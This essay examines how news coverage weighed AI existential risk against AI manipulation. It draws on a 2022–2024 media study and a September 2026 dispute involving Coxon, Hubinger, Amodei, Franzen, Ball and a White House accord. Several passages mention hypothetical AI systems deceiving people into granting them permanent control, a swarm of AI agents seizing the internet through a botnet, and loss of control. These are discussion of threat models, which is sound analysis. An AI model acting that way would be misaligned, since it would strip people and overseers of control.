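Existential risk was a minority subject in the news before the autumn of 2026. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used GPT-4o to find the 16,312 articles that reported harms or risks and to sort those risks into categories, with each article able to count in more than one.

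| Type of risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal risks of all kinds | 50.6% |
| Economic risks | 25.3% |
| Deception and manipulation | 18.5% |
| Privacy | 13.6% |
| Discrimination and bias | 13.0% |
| Existential risks | 7.2% |

The societal category includes both economic risks and manipulation. Articles about deception and manipulation outnumbered those about existential risk by more than two to one, so extinction probably had not crowded manipulation out of the news. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risks somewhat more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% versus 6.8%).

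The count is approximate. Paywalls and missing pages kept the researchers from reading about three-quarters of the articles they had selected, and GPT-4o put about 15% of a sample of 1,060 risks in a clearly wrong category. A passing mention also counted as much as a front-page story. The method reproduces the two-category framing because GPT-4o had to give each risk a single label, so it could label an AI that manipulates people into giving it power as existential or as manipulation, but not both.

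Evidence about funding is thinner. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, who found that organisations working on AI ethics kept receiving money as concern about existential risk grew, and that online searches for AI ethics held steady or increased. These findings are evidence against a collapse in support for work on present harms, but they can't show whether those organisations would have received more money if funders had never heard of existential risk.

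### The dispute of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the industry. He accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Coxon thought their safety work was inadequate to the pressure the companies were under, though he did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not decide alone whether to develop such systems.

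Coxon wrote that people building AI believed it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%. Readers who combined the two remarks might have concluded that the chance was 10% by 2030, an estimate neither man gave.

Days later, Anthropic's chief executive called for AI companies to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, and that democracies coordinate limits on the pace of progress and then seek agreements with authoritarian states. His opening list of dangers includes loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption, but not manipulation. He mentions manipulation later, among the abilities that AI models did not have to any significant degree in 2023.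 In an earlier essay, which Semafor summarised in January 2026, he also warned that autocratic states might use AI for repression.

Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He expected the possible damage to grow after that if AI became more powerful without safeguards. The botnet itself would be catastrophic but not existential. Franzen mentioned this forecast right after Hubinger's estimate, as part of the same round of "AI doomsaying", which makes the difference in severity easy to miss.

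#### Replies about probability and replies about priorities

Franzen, a technology journalist, disputes that extinction is probable. He argues that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value it, and that people could fight back using other AI systems. The first argument holds only if understanding human values leads an AI to share them, and Carlsmith's chess machine is a reason to doubt that. The second depends on people having powerful AI systems they can trust, and Hubinger had just admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence.

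Franzen worries less about extinction than about people using AI to "oppress, hurt and kill" each other. That danger is much broader than manipulation. His ranking depends partly on how likely he thinks each danger is. If he accepted Hubinger's estimate, he would need another reason to worry more about misuse, which might be that misuse could also cause extinction.

The science writer Philip Ball makes a different objection in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. He argues that the real answer to Coxon and Hubinger is "not about the numbers or probabilities, but the framing". He thinks the AI industry has set the terms of the debate, and that journalists have too readily assumed that people who build a technology know best what it will do. Ball complains that when Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", the presenter could respond only with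 shock. A month later, a newspaper quoted Hinton as putting the chance at 1%, so a follow-up question might have been revealing.

Ball's objection could hold even if Hubinger's probability were right, because journalists should still ask how he reached it and what his employer might gain from it. But the source of a claim doesn't settle whether it is true. Ball himself notes that Bostrom published a book about the danger in 2014, seven years before Anthropic existed, which makes it harder to treat the story as the industry's invention.

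Other critics argue about priorities without relying on a low probability of extinction. Swoboda and colleagues cite Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch, who argued in 2023 for concentrating on known problems such as misinformation, biased data and loss of privacy. Someone could accept a serious chance of extinction and still agree with her, for example because nobody knows how to reduce it. By contrast, Sauvik Das of Carnegie Mellon University, quoted in ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026), called the media hype about existential risk "disproportionate to its likelihood of happening". Testing this claim would require an agreed probability and a new count of news stories, since the count by Allaham and colleagues ended almost two years earlier.

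#### What governments and companies did next

Three weeks after Coxon resigned, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on superintelligence at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

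Critics who think that talk of existential risk helps executives avoid regulation could cite the accord, since executives took part in the negotiations and the result was self-regulation. But Trump had publicly played down the danger, so excessive fear of extinction doesn't easily explain his preference for voluntary measures. And not all the executives wanted to stop at self-regulation. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called for laws requiring risk assessments, audits and limits on how fast AI systems can improve themselves.

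### How to talk about both dangers

A speaker can avoid much of this confusion by separately stating the outcome, the method and who is responsible. "AI could destroy us" leaves listeners to guess whether everyone would die or people would survive but lose power. "An AI system could deceive people into giving it permanent control" specifies an outcome, a method and the system responsible. A speaker who gives a probability also needs to specify a definite event and a deadline.

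It helps to avoid calling manipulation "real" and existential risk "hypothetical". Chatbots are already used for fraud, but a permanent dictatorship built on AI propaganda is as hypothetical as an AI takeover. A speaker who thinks manipulation deserves more money can say so and explain whether that is because extinction is unlikely, because work on manipulation is more effective, or because too few people work on it.

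Speakers should also avoid overstating the connection. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe their work as a bridge between two "seemingly distinct areas of study", but they call it only a first step and suggest that later researchers estimate how likely the different routes to catastrophe are. For now, saying that manipulation could contribute to an existential catastrophe is safer than presenting every deepfake as a step towards one.

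A short warning can still mention both dangers, for example: "AI already helps criminals to deceive people. The same ability could help a future AI system, or a ruler who controls one, to gain power that nobody could ever take back." This is only nine words longer than the 2023 statement, and someone who doubts the second sentence can still act on the first. But it would probably attract fewer signatures, because people who agree that AI could cause extinction may disagree about whether manipulation would play a part.
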